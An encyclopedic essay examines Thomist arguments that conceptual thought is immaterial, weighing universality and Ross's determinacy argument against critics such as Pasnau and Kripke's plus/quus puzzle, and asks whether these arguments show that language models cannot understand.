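# Arguments for the Immateriality of the Intellect and Whether Machines Can Understand

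## The argument in outline and the ideas it depends on

Arguments for the immateriality of the intellect aim to show that human conceptual thought is not wholly a bodily process. They have precursors in Plato and Aristotle, and their classic medieval form comes from Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian whose followers are called Thomists. In this tradition, "intellect" means the power to form concepts, make judgments and reason, as distinct from sensing and imagining. "Immaterial" has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. An activity is immaterial if no bodily organ carries it out, even if it depends on bodily activity to supply what it works on.

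Several Catholic philosophers have recently applied these arguments to artificial intelligence, especially to language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Edmund Lazzari did so in a lecture, *Does AI Have a Soul?* (2025). In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), the American philosopher Edward Feser replied to four academics who had argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Feser objected that this definition is too loose to distinguish intelligence from a good imitation of it, much as "a yellowish metal" fails to distinguish gold from pyrite. He holds that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. Skill at mathematics or language,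 in his view, results from that capacity and is usually a sign of it, but is distinct from it.

### The chain in five steps

Put together, the reasoning from human thought to machines runs like this:

1. Conceptual thought has a certain feature.
2. No physical process has that feature.
3. So conceptual thought is not wholly a physical process.
4. A computer's operations are wholly physical.
5. So a computer does not think, and its outputs mean something only through human minds.

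Thomists have two main candidates for the feature, and the older is universality. A universal is something that many things have in common and that a concept grasps. For example, the concept of a circle covers every possible circle, while a circle on a blackboard has one size and one place. The newer candidate is determinacy, which the American philosopher James Ross put forward in 1992. A thought is determinate if it has one definite form and no form incompatible with it, as when someone is really adding and not doing something that merely matches addition so far.

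With either feature, step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. If thoughts have a property that physical processes cannot have, then thoughts are not just physical processes. Anyone who rejects this conclusion therefore has to dispute step 1 or step 2.

The argument needs a stronger version of step 1 to rule out thinking machines than to reach its conclusion about human beings. To show that something in human thought is not physical, Ross needs only the premise that *some* thought is determinate, as Feser argues in a 2017 blog post defending him. But to show that a computer never thinks, *every* act of thinking must be determinate. If half of human thinking were not, then for all the argument shows, that half might be physical and a machine might do it too. According to *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Feser, 2013), Ross did hold the stronger view that all thinking has a determinate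 aspect, though he argued mainly from logic and mathematics, where determinacy is easiest to demonstrate.

Nearly everyone on both sides accepts step 4, but a Thomist cannot defend it by pointing out that a computer is made of matter, since human beings have bodies too, and they think. The Thomist has to claim that a computer has nothing besides its physical operations. Thomists support this claim by arguing that a computer is an artifact. Feser argues that whether a circuit counts as performing a given logical operation or as malfunctioning depends on what its designer intended, whereas a living thing has its functions by nature.

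The second half of step 5 needs a further premise, that the relevant kind of meaning originates only in minds. Without it, the claim that a computer does not think does not imply that its words have only the meaning people give them. Some philosophers hold, for example, that tree rings carry information about a tree's age whether or not anyone reads them, even though tree rings do not think.

### Sense and intellect

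Aquinas presents his view of the mind as a middle course between two earlier views. In *The Essence of the Human Soul*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he reports that the earliest Greek philosophers did not distinguish sensing from understanding and attributed both to the body. Plato distinguished them but attributed both to an incorporeal soul. Aristotle, whom Aquinas follows, held that understanding, unlike sensing, does not need a bodily organ.

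Sense here includes memory and imagination as well as the five senses. Scholastic writers call the products of memory and imagination phantasms, which are mental images and the like, each of something particular. A dog has all of these. It sees its bowl, remembers where the bowl was yesterday and wants what is in it. On this view, though, the dog has no grasp of what a bowl *is*. A person does, and can apply that understanding to bowls in general, use it in a judgment ("bowls are containers") and reason from it.

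To argue that sensing needs an organ but understanding does not, Aquinas first points to how the senses behave. Color changes the pupil of the eye, and very intense objects damage the senses. By contrast, understanding something very difficult seems to make a person better able to understand easier things afterwards. This is a real difference between understanding and eyesight, but it is weak evidence that understanding has no organ, because muscles are organs and training with heavy loads makes light ones easier to lift.

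His main argument is more ambitious. Humans can know the natures of all bodies through the intellect. But something that can know a range of things must not have any of them in its own nature, because that would interfere with knowing the others. A sick person whose tongue is coated with a bitter humor finds everything bitter, and a liquid poured into a colored glass seems to have the color of the glass. If the intellect were a body, or worked through a bodily organ, the nature of that body or organ would prevent it from knowing other bodies. He concludes that the intellect is not a body and does not work through one.

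The examples give the principle only limited support. A camera is made of metal and glass, yet it can photograph metal and glass. A Thomist can fairly answer that photographing a thing is not knowing its nature, but the argument then depends on what is special about knowing a nature, and the example of the bitter tongue no longer supports it. Alfred Freddoso reads the passage this way in his teaching notes *Philosophical Anthropology*. He takes intellectual knowledge to be distinctive because it is independent of the here and now. For example, a person can think about aardvarks in general with no particular aardvark in mind. This is again the universality of concepts, and recent defenders mostly argue from it or from determinacy.

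The intellect still depends on the body in practice, because Aquinas insists that nobody understands anything without phantasms, and phantasms are bodily. He therefore distinguishes two ways in which an activity can depend on a body. Seeing, for example, depends on the eye as its organ and on color as its object. Understanding, he says, depends on the body only in the second way, since the phantasm is to the intellect what color is to sight.

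So this theory, like materialism, predicts that brain injury will impair thought, and Aquinas noted that a lesion of the organ of imagination stops people from understanding what they knew before. Feser compares thought to a written sentence. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so the proposition is not identical to either string of marks, yet smudging the ink can still make the sentence unreadable. The comparison explains why neuroscience does not refute the theory. But because both views predict the same correlations, the ordinary findings of neuroscience cannot support the theory against materialism either, and the case for it has to rest on steps 1 and 2.

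### Matter, form and the human being

This depends on Aristotle's analysis of natural things into matter and form. Matter is the stuff of a thing, and form is what makes that stuff a thing of its kind. Aristotelians call the form of a living body its soul, so in their sense an oak tree has a soul, just as a person does. Aquinas argues that a body cannot be alive just by being a body, since otherwise stones would be alive. It is alive because it is a body of a certain sort, and the soul is what makes it a body of that sort. He concludes that the soul is not itself a body, but this does not make it something ghostly. Freddoso remarks that the same kind of reasoning would show that the shape of a statue is not a body. Souls differ in the powers they give. A plant's soul accounts for nutrition and reproduction, an animal's adds sensation, desire and movement from place to place, and a human soul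 adds intellect and will.

Aquinas argues that the intellectual soul is the form of the body, and that a human being is one substance, a single thing with both bodily and non-bodily activities. Thomists therefore reject the picture of a spirit operating a body, which readers tend to form when they hear "immaterial intellect." Aquinas attributes that picture to Plato, for whom a human being was a soul using a body. In *The Union of the Soul with the Body*, he replies from experience that the same person who understands is also aware of sensing. Sensing requires a body, so the body is part of the person and not the person's equipment. He adds that if the intellect merely moved the body, as a carpenter moves a saw, Socrates' understanding would belong to him only as carpentry belongs to the saw, and we would have no reason to say that Socrates himself understands.

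This union is the least familiar part of the theory and arguably the most strained. If the soul is the form of a body, it is hard to see how it can have an activity in which the body takes no part. The shape of a statue does nothing apart from the bronze. Aquinas considers a version of this objection, that a power cannot be more abstract than the essence it comes from. He answers with a scale of forms. The form of a compound has operations that the qualities of its elements do not cause. A plant's soul exceeds its matter further, an animal's further still, and the human soul so far that one of its powers, the intellect, is not the power of any organ. The scale makes the position less of an exception, but it does not prove the last step, because every lower form on it still works entirely through matter. For that step Aquinas relies on the separate argument that understanding has no organ.

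The theory can avoid a standard objection to dualism, that it leaves an unbridgeable gap between thought and behavior. Feser suggests treating the neural activity and the intellectual activity as the material and formal sides of one event, rather than as two events that have to interact causally.

### Consciousness, intentionality and rationality

The Thomist argument against materialism concerns rationality. Most other present-day arguments against materialism concern feeling, such as why there is something it is like to taste coffee and whether a complete account of the brain could explain it. Feser takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor a list of three problems that minds pose for materialists. The problem of consciousness is how anything material could have subjective experience. The problem of intentionality is how anything material could be *about* something, as a belief about Paris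 is about Paris. The problem of rationality, as Feser understands it, is how anything material could form concepts, combine them into judgments and move between judgments by logic. Feser says that for Aristotelians, only rationality poses the decisive challenge.

His reason comes from the history of the idea of matter. Descartes, Locke and other early modern philosophers described matter as colorless, odorless particles with no purposes or tendencies of their own. That description leaves no place in matter for the look of a red rose or the fact that a desire is about something, so both seem immaterial. Aristotelians never accepted it. They hold that a match is by nature directed toward producing flame and a dog's hunger toward food, and that both match and dog are entirely material. They also regard pains and tickles as states of a living body. They therefore take the failure of a mechanistic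 account of experience as evidence against the mechanistic idea of matter, and they think it leaves open whether experience is bodily.

Evidence about whether machines feel is therefore irrelevant to the Thomist argument. If a future computer turned out to feel pain, a Thomist could class it with the animals and still deny that it had any concepts. Proof that a computer feels nothing would not by itself show that it cannot reason. Not every religious critic of AI argues this way. In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, Menuge (2025) argues that a machine cannot recognize that it is caught in an endless loop because such recognition requires self-consciousness. He leans more toward Augustine's dualism of soul and body than toward Aquinas. Someone might accept either argument and reject the other.

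### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, trained to predict text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how it works. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", then replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model maps each number to a vector, a long list of values learned in training. Attention layers then adjust each vector based on the earlier text, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal-related features if "baseball" has already appeared. The last stage turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the first and largest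 phase of training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's values so that it better predicts the next token across huge amounts of text. Developers then train it further on examples of following instructions, on human ratings of its answers, and on working through a problem in intermediate tokens before replying.

Critics emphasize that meaning does not appear in that description. Menuge observes that a model can rate "mat" a more likely ending than "aardvark" for "The cat sat on the …" without knowing what a cat or a mat is. Feser argues that all algorithms respond to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. Because the letters "love" usually express the concept of love, a program that tracks the letters closely enough can produce text much like that of a person who has the concept. He compares this to stage magic, where improving a trick makes it more convincing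 but does not bring it any closer to real magic.

However, a description at one level can leave out what is present at another. An account of a brain in terms of ion channels and firing rates does not mention meaning either, yet the brain's owner may understand a great deal. Keller and Eisenmann make a related point against critics who infer that nothing like cognition can result from training as simple as next-token prediction. Feser can answer this because he denies that the firing of neurons is sufficient for human understanding. But his answer is justified only if no physical process can have the feature that makes thought conceptual, which is step 2 of the chain. The mechanics of tokens and vectors show that a language model is a physical system doing arithmetic. Whether such a system could also understand depends on what concepts are and whether anything physical could amount to having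 one.

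## Universality: grasping what a triangle is and picturing one

A person who pictures a triangle pictures one with particular angles and side lengths, such as a right triangle or an equilateral one. A person who knows what a triangle is, a closed figure with three straight sides, knows something true of every triangle. Aquinas uses the word "abstraction" for the intellect's move from particular things, sensed or imagined, to a universal concept like this. Robert Pasnau explains in *Abstract Truth in Thomas Aquinas* that, for Aquinas, the proper objects of the intellect are the natures of material things, which it conceives universally through abstraction. The argument from universality starts from the difference between concepts and pictures and tries to show that no bodily organ could have a concept.

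### Concepts and pictures

Feser takes his examples from older textbooks of scholastic logic and from Descartes. The circle on the blackboard comes from G. H. Joyce, who adds that a mental image of a circle must also have a definite size, whereas Euclid's definition applies to every circle anyone ever drew. Likewise, a man pictured in the mind has a certain height and hair color, while the concept of a man specifies neither.

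Celestine Bittle gives the example of a row of trees. Most people can easily imagine five trees, but few can imagine exactly fifty, as opposed to forty-nine or fifty-one, and nobody can imagine exactly 5,000. Yet 5,000,000 trees are as easy to understand as five, and nobody who can count confuses that number with 4,999,999. Descartes made a similar point with polygons. In the imagination, a figure with 1,000 sides looks much like one with 10,000, and both look like a circle. But a geometer can easily tell these figures apart in thought, or tell the 1,000-sided figure from one with 1,002 sides.

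Joyce's circle illustrates generality, while the trees and the polygons illustrate precision. An image of a very long row of trees is blurrier than an image of five trees, but no more general. Both kinds of example make a convincing case against identifying concepts with mental images. People can also think about law or certainty without picturing anything, except perhaps the word.

Few materialists today believe that concepts are pictures, so Feser extends the point to anything that scientists might find in a brain. If thinking about circles made neurons fire in a circular pattern, that pattern would be one more circular thing, with a size, a place and a material that other circles do not share. It would also be imperfect, so its shape alone would not settle whether it was a circle, an oval or a polygon with 1,000 sides. Cognitive scientists more often propose that the brain uses something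 like maps or sentences. Feser thinks these are even worse candidates for concepts, because a map resembles what it represents less closely than a picture does, and a sentence does not resemble it at all.

This argument generalizes too quickly from pictures to everything physical. Matter can represent very precise differences. Twenty-three on-off switches have more than eight million settings, enough to give 4,999,999 and 5,000,000 different settings. A symbol also does not have to resemble all circles to stand for them. The printed word "circle" has one size and one place, but it applies to every circle.

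Gyula Klima, a philosopher at Fordham University who defends Aquinas's argument, accepts that words are both material and universal. But Klima (2009) argues that words are universal only because people use them to express concepts, whereas the universality of concepts does not depend on convention. A Thomist can say the same about the switches, which stand for numbers because engineers decided that they should. This answer is reasonable, but it changes what the Thomist has to prove. A physical symbol can be one particular thing and still represent something general, so the Thomist needs a reason why nothing physical could do this without getting its meaning from a mind.

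### The argument from knowing all bodies

In his early commentary on the *Sentences* of Peter Lombard, Aquinas gives three reasons for holding that understanding has no bodily organ. The first is that the intellect can understand all bodily forms. The second is that it understands universals, while an organ can take in only particular likenesses. The third is that it understands itself, which he thinks no power with an organ can do. Only the first two concern universality. The first is about the range of things the intellect can know, and the second is about the way it knows them.

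The argument from range goes back to Aristotle's *De Anima* (III.4). Lang (2003), in *Aquinas's Impediment Argument for the Spirituality of the Human Intellect*, calls it the impediment argument, after the idea that a nature of its own would impede the mind. Aristotle concludes that the mind has no nature except a capacity, and that it is not actually any real thing before it thinks. He reasons that if it were blended with the body, it would be warm or cold, or would have an organ as the senses do. Aquinas's version in the *Summa Theologiae* (I.75.2) uses the examples of the bitter tongue and the colored glass. He argues that something able to know a range of natures cannot have any of them as its own, so the intellect can neither be a body nor have a bodily organ.

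However, interference need not prevent accurate knowledge. USU Philosophy's *Aquinas on the incorporeality of the intellect* (2008), a step-by-step commentary, points out that someone in tinted goggles can work out the real colors of things in a room by compensating for the tint. Assuming that no material system could compensate would beg the question.

In a debate with Pasnau published by the Society for Medieval Logic and Metaphysics (2001), Klima raised two more problems with the principle before trying to repair it. First, if knowing a form means taking it in, a power that must lack every form it can know could never know anything. Second, having one form does not generally stop a thing from acquiring another, since otherwise nothing could change.

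His repair distinguishes two ways of receiving a form. Cookie dough that receives the shape of a star-shaped cutter becomes star-shaped. A person who sees a red apple receives its color without turning red, because the person receives only information about the color. This second way of receiving a form isn't ghostly, and Klima compares it to how a music CD stores sounds as tiny pits.

Given that distinction, the principle needs rewording. Klima's example is infrared-sensitive film, which records the temperatures of objects as patches of discoloration. The film's own temperature does no harm, and the film would be useless only if it were permanently discolored. So a recording medium can have features of the kind it records, but no fixed features of the kind it records *with*. This weakens the original argument, because a brain could have a fixed bodily nature and still know all bodily natures,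 provided that whatever it records with, perhaps its patterns of firing, can vary.

Klima tries to close this gap with a dilemma. He argues that the features the intellect uses to represent things either belong to the range of material natures or lie outside it. If they belong to it, having one by nature would block the rest. If they lie outside it, they are immaterial. Pasnau replies that these features could be material without being the natures of things. He imagines a mind that represents cows, stones and electrons by elaborate patterns in shades of gray. Probably no mind works like that, but the argument has to show that none could.

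One of Klima's two main answers is about numbers. An intellect can also understand patterns of gray, so each pattern would need another pattern to represent it. A finite supply would be used up representing the patterns themselves, leaving none to represent cows. An infinite supply would avoid the problem, but then Pasnau would have to show that a finite brain can have infinitely many states. This answer works only if a human intellect really can represent every material nature, each by a form of its own. Nobody has ever represented more than a finite number of natures, so it is hard to see what evidence could show that we have an unlimited capacity that a brain must lack.

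The other answer adapts Bertrand Russell's paradox about sets. It concerns the concept of all and only those concepts that do not represent themselves. If this concept represents itself, it does not, and if it does not, it does. Klima concludes that it must lie outside the range of material forms. But making the concept immaterial does not remove the contradiction, because we can also ask whether immaterial concepts represent themselves, so the paradox is a puzzle for every theory of concepts.

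Even sympathetic readers have largely given up on this argument. *Looking Forward to the Past* (Fadok 2006), a thesis by a Dominican, concludes that it cannot be saved and finds more promise in the argument from universal concepts. Klima himself defended only the argument from universal concepts in 2009, because he thought it had the best chance of working.

### The argument from universal concepts

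This argument appears later in the same question of the *Summa* (I.75.5). O'Callaghan (2015), in *The Immaterial Soul and Its Discontents*, quotes the passage in full. Its steps are these:

1. Whatever a thing receives, it receives in its own manner.
2. To know something is to have its form in oneself.
3. The intellect knows natures "absolutely." For example, it knows a stone simply as a stone, and not only as this stone here.
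4. So the intellect has the form of a stone in that absolute way.
5. Matter makes forms individual. If the intellect consisted of matter and form, it would receive forms as individuals and know only particular things, as the senses do.
6. So the intellect does not consist of matter and form.

Step 5 relies on Aquinas's view that two exactly similar stones are distinct because each is a different portion of matter in a different place. In the *Disputed Questions on the Soul* (translated into English by John Patrick Rowan in 1949), Aquinas holds that universals exist in reality only in individual things, and that understanding them requires abstracting from everything that makes those things individual. He argues in Article 14 that because the intellect knows universals, it must receive forms in a completely immaterial way, so it has an existence of its own and cannot perish. Foster, in *Aquinas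 on the Immateriality of the Intellect*, observes that Aquinas's case for the immortality of the soul rests on the intellect's immateriality.

Thoughts, however, are individual too. As O'Callaghan points out, a person's thought about dogs this morning is a different event from their thought about dogs yesterday. Aquinas also insists that each human being has a separate intellect. If being individual prevented something from representing generally, immaterial thoughts could not represent generally either. The obstacle must therefore be specific to matter, and step 5 does not explain what it is.

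### The content fallacy

Pasnau made the best-known objection in a 1998 article, "Aquinas and the Content Fallacy," and Joseph Novak had made a similar one in 1987. The fallacy is to confuse what a thought is about with what the thought itself is like. In Feser's illustration, Bob's thinking about a red sports car does not make his thought red. In O'Callaghan's, a painting of a pipe does not smoke. Aquinas seems to commit this fallacy when he argues that the intellect is free of matter because it knows universals, which are free of matter.

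John Haldane, a Scottish philosopher sympathetic to Aquinas, accepted in 2006 that the argument of I.75.5 commits the fallacy as it stands, and proposed a repair. The objection depends on separating a thought's content from whatever carries it, as one separates the pipe in the painting from the canvas. Haldane suggested that in intellectual thought the act of thinking is identical with its content, so if the content is immaterial, the act is too.

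O'Callaghan replies that this proves too much. Part of the content of the concept *dog* is that dogs can bark, so if the thought is its content, the thought should be able to bark. Haldane could answer that barking belongs to the things that fall under the concept, while being universal and immaterial belongs to the concept itself. But that answer brings back the distinction between content and carrier that he gave up. His repair would also make the soul an abstract universal, whereas Aquinas held that each person has an individual soul.

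O'Callaghan defends Aquinas by arguing that Pasnau and Haldane both misread the text. To commit the fallacy, Aquinas would have to believe that what we know is an immaterial universal, and he denies this. When we know what a dog is, we know the nature of actual dogs, which includes flesh and bones. Universality belongs to the way this nature exists in the mind. Aquinas even criticizes Plato for the reverse mistake of inferring from the universality of thought that the things we think about must be universal.

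The defense clears Aquinas of the fallacy but greatly weakens his conclusion. According to O'Callaghan, I.75.5 shows only that the soul is a form and does not itself contain matter. In that sense the shape of a bronze sphere and the soul of an oak tree are also immaterial, and a materialist need not object to either. O'Callaghan thinks that if Aquinas has an argument against materialism in this part of the *Summa*, it is the argument from knowing all bodies, which Haldane regards as beyond repair.

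Feser believes that a more charitable reading keeps the stronger conclusion. He puts the argument in this form:

1. The objects of thought have a property X, which entails that they are immaterial.
2. Thought itself also has X.
3. So thought is immaterial.

This argument is valid, and it does not commit the content fallacy, because premise 2 is directly about thought. Feser says that for Aquinas, X is universality. On this account, our thoughts about circles when we do geometry apply to every circle without exception, as the universal *circle* does, and neither the thoughts nor the universal could do so if they were material.

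It is hard to find a single property X that makes both premises true. Circularity is universal because every circle has it, whereas a thought about circles is universal because it is *about* every circle. If X means being a feature that many things share, premise 2 is false, since wheels and coins do not have the thought. If X means applying to many things by being about them, premise 2 is true, but the printed word "circle", which is made of ink, also has X. To exclude the word, X has to mean applying to many things without borrowed meaning. Premise 1 then becomes the claim that nothing material can have that property, which materialists deny.

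Feser's form of the argument therefore assumes what is in dispute, unless a Thomist has independent support for premise 1. His other choice for X, determinacy, avoids this ambiguity. When a person infers "the street is wet" from "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining", the reasoning seems to have a form of inference, not merely to be about one.

### Would a triangle detector be universal?

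Klima (2009) tries to supply the missing support. When someone looks at a group of colored patches, the pattern of firing in the retina records the arrangement of the patches through its own arrangement. The organ's spatial features carry the information that the thing seen is *this* one, here and now. A universal concept has to leave that information out. Klima infers that the concept needs a medium with no spatial features, and so an immaterial one. In a later talk, *Language and Intelligence, Artificial vs. Natural* (2022), he reduces the argument to three lines. If a natural representation (one that does not depend on convention) is material, then it is singular, that is, it represents a particular thing as that particular thing. Some of the intellect's natural representations are not singular. So those representations are not material.

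If this argument works, it answers the charge of fallacy, because it gives a reason to infer what a representation is made of from what it is about. Klima grants that the link between being material and being singular is not logically necessary, but he takes it to be a necessity of nature and thinks it plausible given how the senses work. However, the example of the retina shows only that spatial features *can* carry information about place. The argument requires that they always do, and many physical processes discard such information. For example, the level of a pond after a storm depends on how much rain fell into it, not on where each drop landed.

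John Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher in Paris, had already offered a counterexample. A thirsty horse wants water, rather than any particular water, and drinks whatever it finds first. Its appetite is a bodily power, yet it is directed at its object in a general way.

Klima replies that Buridan has confused indifference with universality. A snapshot of an egg may not show which egg it depicts, but it still represents only that egg, not all eggs. Nor does it distinguish the egg from a marble copy. A universal representation comes from sorting what is essential from what is accidental across a huge number of experiences, and it covers all possible eggs while excluding the marble one. A universal representation of the egg's shape would be something like the mathematical formula for an ellipsoid, which gives exact information about every possible shape of that kind.

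The distinction is a good one, but the snapshot is an awkward example for Klima. The snapshot is material, yet its visible features do not reveal which egg it shows. By his own account, one would have to look up when and where someone took it. So a material representation can lack the identifying information that, on his theory, its material features should carry. The snapshot is singular because of its history, since it came from one egg.

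A network of cells that has been exposed to thousands of triangles might give the same signal whenever a triangle comes into view, whatever its size, color or position. Each signal is a single event with a single cause. But the network's readiness to give the signal developed from many triangles, by keeping what they had in common and dropping what varied, and it extends to new triangles. That readiness is much closer to Klima's description of abstraction than a snapshot is. If universality means covering indefinitely many cases while leaving out what makes each one individual, an entirely physical network can have it.

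The detector still does not have the concept of a triangle. It would respond to a figure with very slightly curved sides, and it would not respond to a triangle too large to see or to a verbal description of one. It could not work out that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Feser makes a related point against the philosopher Paul Churchland, whose book *Plato's Camera* (2012) describes the brain as capturing "abstract universals" in patterns of activation across large groups of neurons. Concepts combine into judgments, which are true or false and are logically related to one another. Churchland says the ordinary notion of truth does not apply to his patterns, so Feser accuses him of changing the subject.

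Materialists can accept all of this about simple detectors. The detector fails because it lacks precision and a place in a system of judgment and inference, not because it is physical and particular. A materialist will suggest that a larger physical system could have both, for instance by connecting the detector to a definition of triangles and to rules for drawing conclusions from it. Klima would not accept that such a system forms concepts as people do, and he uses his account of abstraction to argue that AI cannot do everything with language that people can. But the universality of concepts does not by itself show that he is right. Pasnau rejected both of Klima's reconstructions in the Society for Medieval Logic and Metaphysics debate, but wrote that he had often felt a persuasive argument from universal concepts "lurking just beyond my grasp." To rule out the larger system, a Thomist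 has to show that no physical process could really follow the rules for reasoning about triangles, or that the system's symbols could never mean anything on their own.

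## Determinacy: why Ross held that no machine adds

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, tried to show that no physical process can really follow a rule. He took his examples from arithmetic and logic, and concluded that a calculator does not add, however many correct answers it gives. Feser sets out the argument in three lines, which he takes from one of its critics, Peter Dillard:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
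2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

"Formal thinking" here means thinking in logic and mathematics, such as adding, squaring or drawing a valid inference. Ross's own wording is more cautious. His premise is that *some* thinking is determinate, and he concludes that such thinking cannot be *wholly* physical. Like Aquinas, he allows that thinking may depend on the body.

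### A whole function in a single act

A person who adds 12 and 4 gets 16, and so does a person who squares 4, but only the second is squaring. For Ross, the difference lies in the form of the thinking. Squaring has the form N × N = N², and whoever squares 4 is doing something that would have given 25 for 5 and 1,000,000 for 1,000. Ross calls an abstract form like this a pure function. It determines the right result for every possible case, including those nobody will ever work out.

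Determinate thinking has a definite form and excludes every "incompossible" form, meaning any that cannot hold together with it. Addition is incompossible with a rule that matches it up to a million and gives 5 after that, since the two rules require different answers to the same question. Forms can differ and still hold together. Ross notes that a valid inference also has the looser form "P, therefore C", which is not a valid form. He sees no conflict, as long as the inference definitely has some valid form too.

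One of Ross's main examples is modus ponens, the inference from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". The form is valid because no possible inference of that form leads from true premises to a false conclusion, but a person relies on this fact in a single inference. If the person's reasoning only resembled modus ponens, or was indeterminate between modus ponens and a pattern that sometimes leads from truth to falsehood, its form would not guarantee the conclusion. Ross infers that valid reasoning cannot be an approximation, and that the whole function has to be present in the single case.

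Ross says his claim concerns the ability a person exercises in a single case, not how many states a mind can be in. So someone who adds two numbers need not have infinitely many sums in mind. Most instances of modus ponens are too long for anyone to remember, but he considers this limit as incidental as his inability to do modus ponens in Portuguese.

Ross also argues that the function is not a list of inputs and outputs, which he compares to the tail of a comet rather than the comet. He imagines a device that fetches each answer from an address and hands it over in an unopened envelope. The device could match addition every time without adding. Conversely, a person who forgets to carry a digit gets the wrong output but is still adding, though badly.

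A materialist can agree with much of this. It is plausible that adding is the exercise of a general ability, and that this ability can sometimes produce a wrong answer. But a materialist has to hold that some physical thing could have an ability with such a definite form.

### Plus and quus

Ross's case against physical determinacy draws heavily on a puzzle from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book by the American philosopher Saul Kripke. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* works through it in detail. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A skeptic objects that the answer should be 5, because in the past the person never meant addition by "plus". The person meant "quus", which Kripke defines like this:

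- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Since 68 and 57 are not both less than 57, 68 quus 57 is 5. But both rules give 22 for 12 and 10, and both fit every other answer the person has ever given. The choice of 57 does not matter, because there is always some number larger than any a person has added, and the skeptic can use that number instead.

The skeptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but asks what makes it true that the person meant the sum by "plus". Remembering the thought "I mean plus, not quus" does not settle this, because the same question arises about the words in that thought. Explaining adding as counting two heaps of marbles together does not settle it either, because "count" may have meant "quount", a rule that matches counting only for the heaps counted so far. According to Feser, Kripke holds that even what an omniscient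 God knows would not establish which function the person meant.

Ross applies the puzzle to machines, whether they work by gears or electronics. For any adding machine, there is a rival rule that diverges from addition only after the machine has stopped working for good. One of his examples matches addition until 10⁴⁰ years have passed and then gives answers that are one too high. Nothing the machine outputs will distinguish that rule from addition. Even an endless run might not distinguish two functions, since they can agree on all even numbers and differ on odd ones. An endless run also leaves out what the machine would have done given other inputs, because, as Ross points out, it cannot do everything it actually does and also everything it might have done instead.

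For Ross, the indeterminacy is present in every operation, and a later divergence between the machine's outputs and the correct sums only reveals it. If a machine were quadding, its output of 7 for 3 and 4 would be a result of quaddition, even though 7 is also their sum. So if the physical facts do not determine which rule the machine is following now, it is not adding, whether or not its outputs ever differ from the correct sums.

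### Malfunctions and an eight-bit circuit

If a calculator started giving 5 for every large sum, its owner would say that it was broken, not that it had been quadding all along. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, gives Kripke's reply that whether an output counts as a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, which is what is in question. In any real machine, gears stick and components melt, so saying which program it runs always involves some idealization.

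Kripke developed the point in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016) summarizes from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*. A machine malfunctions only *as an implementation of* a particular program, even though "this machine is malfunctioning" looks like a description of a physical object, as "this machine is hot" is. Physics may well settle whether the machine is malfunctioning relative to a given program, but it does not settle which program to judge the machine by. People rarely notice this because they know that somebody designed the machine for a purpose. If the object had just fallen from the sky, they would have no designer's intentions to go by.

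Ordinary hardware provides an example without any invented functions. A simple circuit for adding eight-digit binary numbers can represent only the whole numbers from 0 to 255. Given 200 and 100, it outputs 44. The sum, 300, is 100101100 in binary, which has nine digits. The circuit has room for only the last eight, 00101100, which represent 44.

This result is wrong as ordinary addition but correct as addition modulo 256, in which the number after 255 is 0, much as the hour after 12 on a clock is 1. The two functions agree on every pair of numbers whose sum is 255 or less, and programmers use both. So the same voltages in the same wires can be a mistake or a correct answer, depending on which function the circuit is supposed to compute.

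An engineer could reasonably prefer the second description. It fits everything the circuit does when it is working, whereas under the first, the outputs for almost half of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs are errors. But Ross's argument allows for further rivals, such as a function that agrees with addition modulo 256 until the circuit burns out and differs from it afterwards. The main objections to his view of physical processes concern whether such rivals are as good as the obvious description.

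### Grue, gavagai and points on a curve

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had earlier invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about prediction. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

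Ross takes the general form of his argument from Goodman. He argues that any physical process has two incompatible descriptions that fit everything that happens and differ only about what would have happened in other circumstances. He calls this "amplified grueness" and applies it even to the entire cosmos. He compares it to drawing a curve through a finite set of points, since a different curve can always be drawn through the same points.

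Ross also cites W. V. Quine but does not discuss Quine's example, which Feser supplies. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit". Quine argues that each would fit everything the speaker does, given enough adjustments elsewhere in the translation. Feser thinks Kripke's puzzle is more useful to Ross, because Quine assumes that only behavior can be evidence of meaning, whereas Kripke's skeptic also allows people to appeal to their own thoughts and feelings.

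### Simulating and realizing

Ramos-Díaz, in *From Indeterminacy to Immateriality*, calls this line of thought the "Kripke-Ross argument", but Kripke and Ross draw different conclusions from the puzzle. Kripke's skeptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by "plus". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts this but holds that people can still properly say that Jones means plus if they have observed, in enough cases, that Jones uses the word as the rest of the community does.

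Ross thinks there is a fact of the matter about whether a machine adds, and that it does not. He argues that anything that realizes addition must exclude every function incompatible with it. If nothing about the machine excludes quaddition, it does not realize addition, and by the same reasoning it does not realize quaddition either. The machine *simulates* addition, which means that it reliably gets the results addition would give. He writes that it adds "the way puppets walk". A flight simulator can train a pilot although nobody flies, and Ross accepts that a machine may get sums right more reliably than people do.

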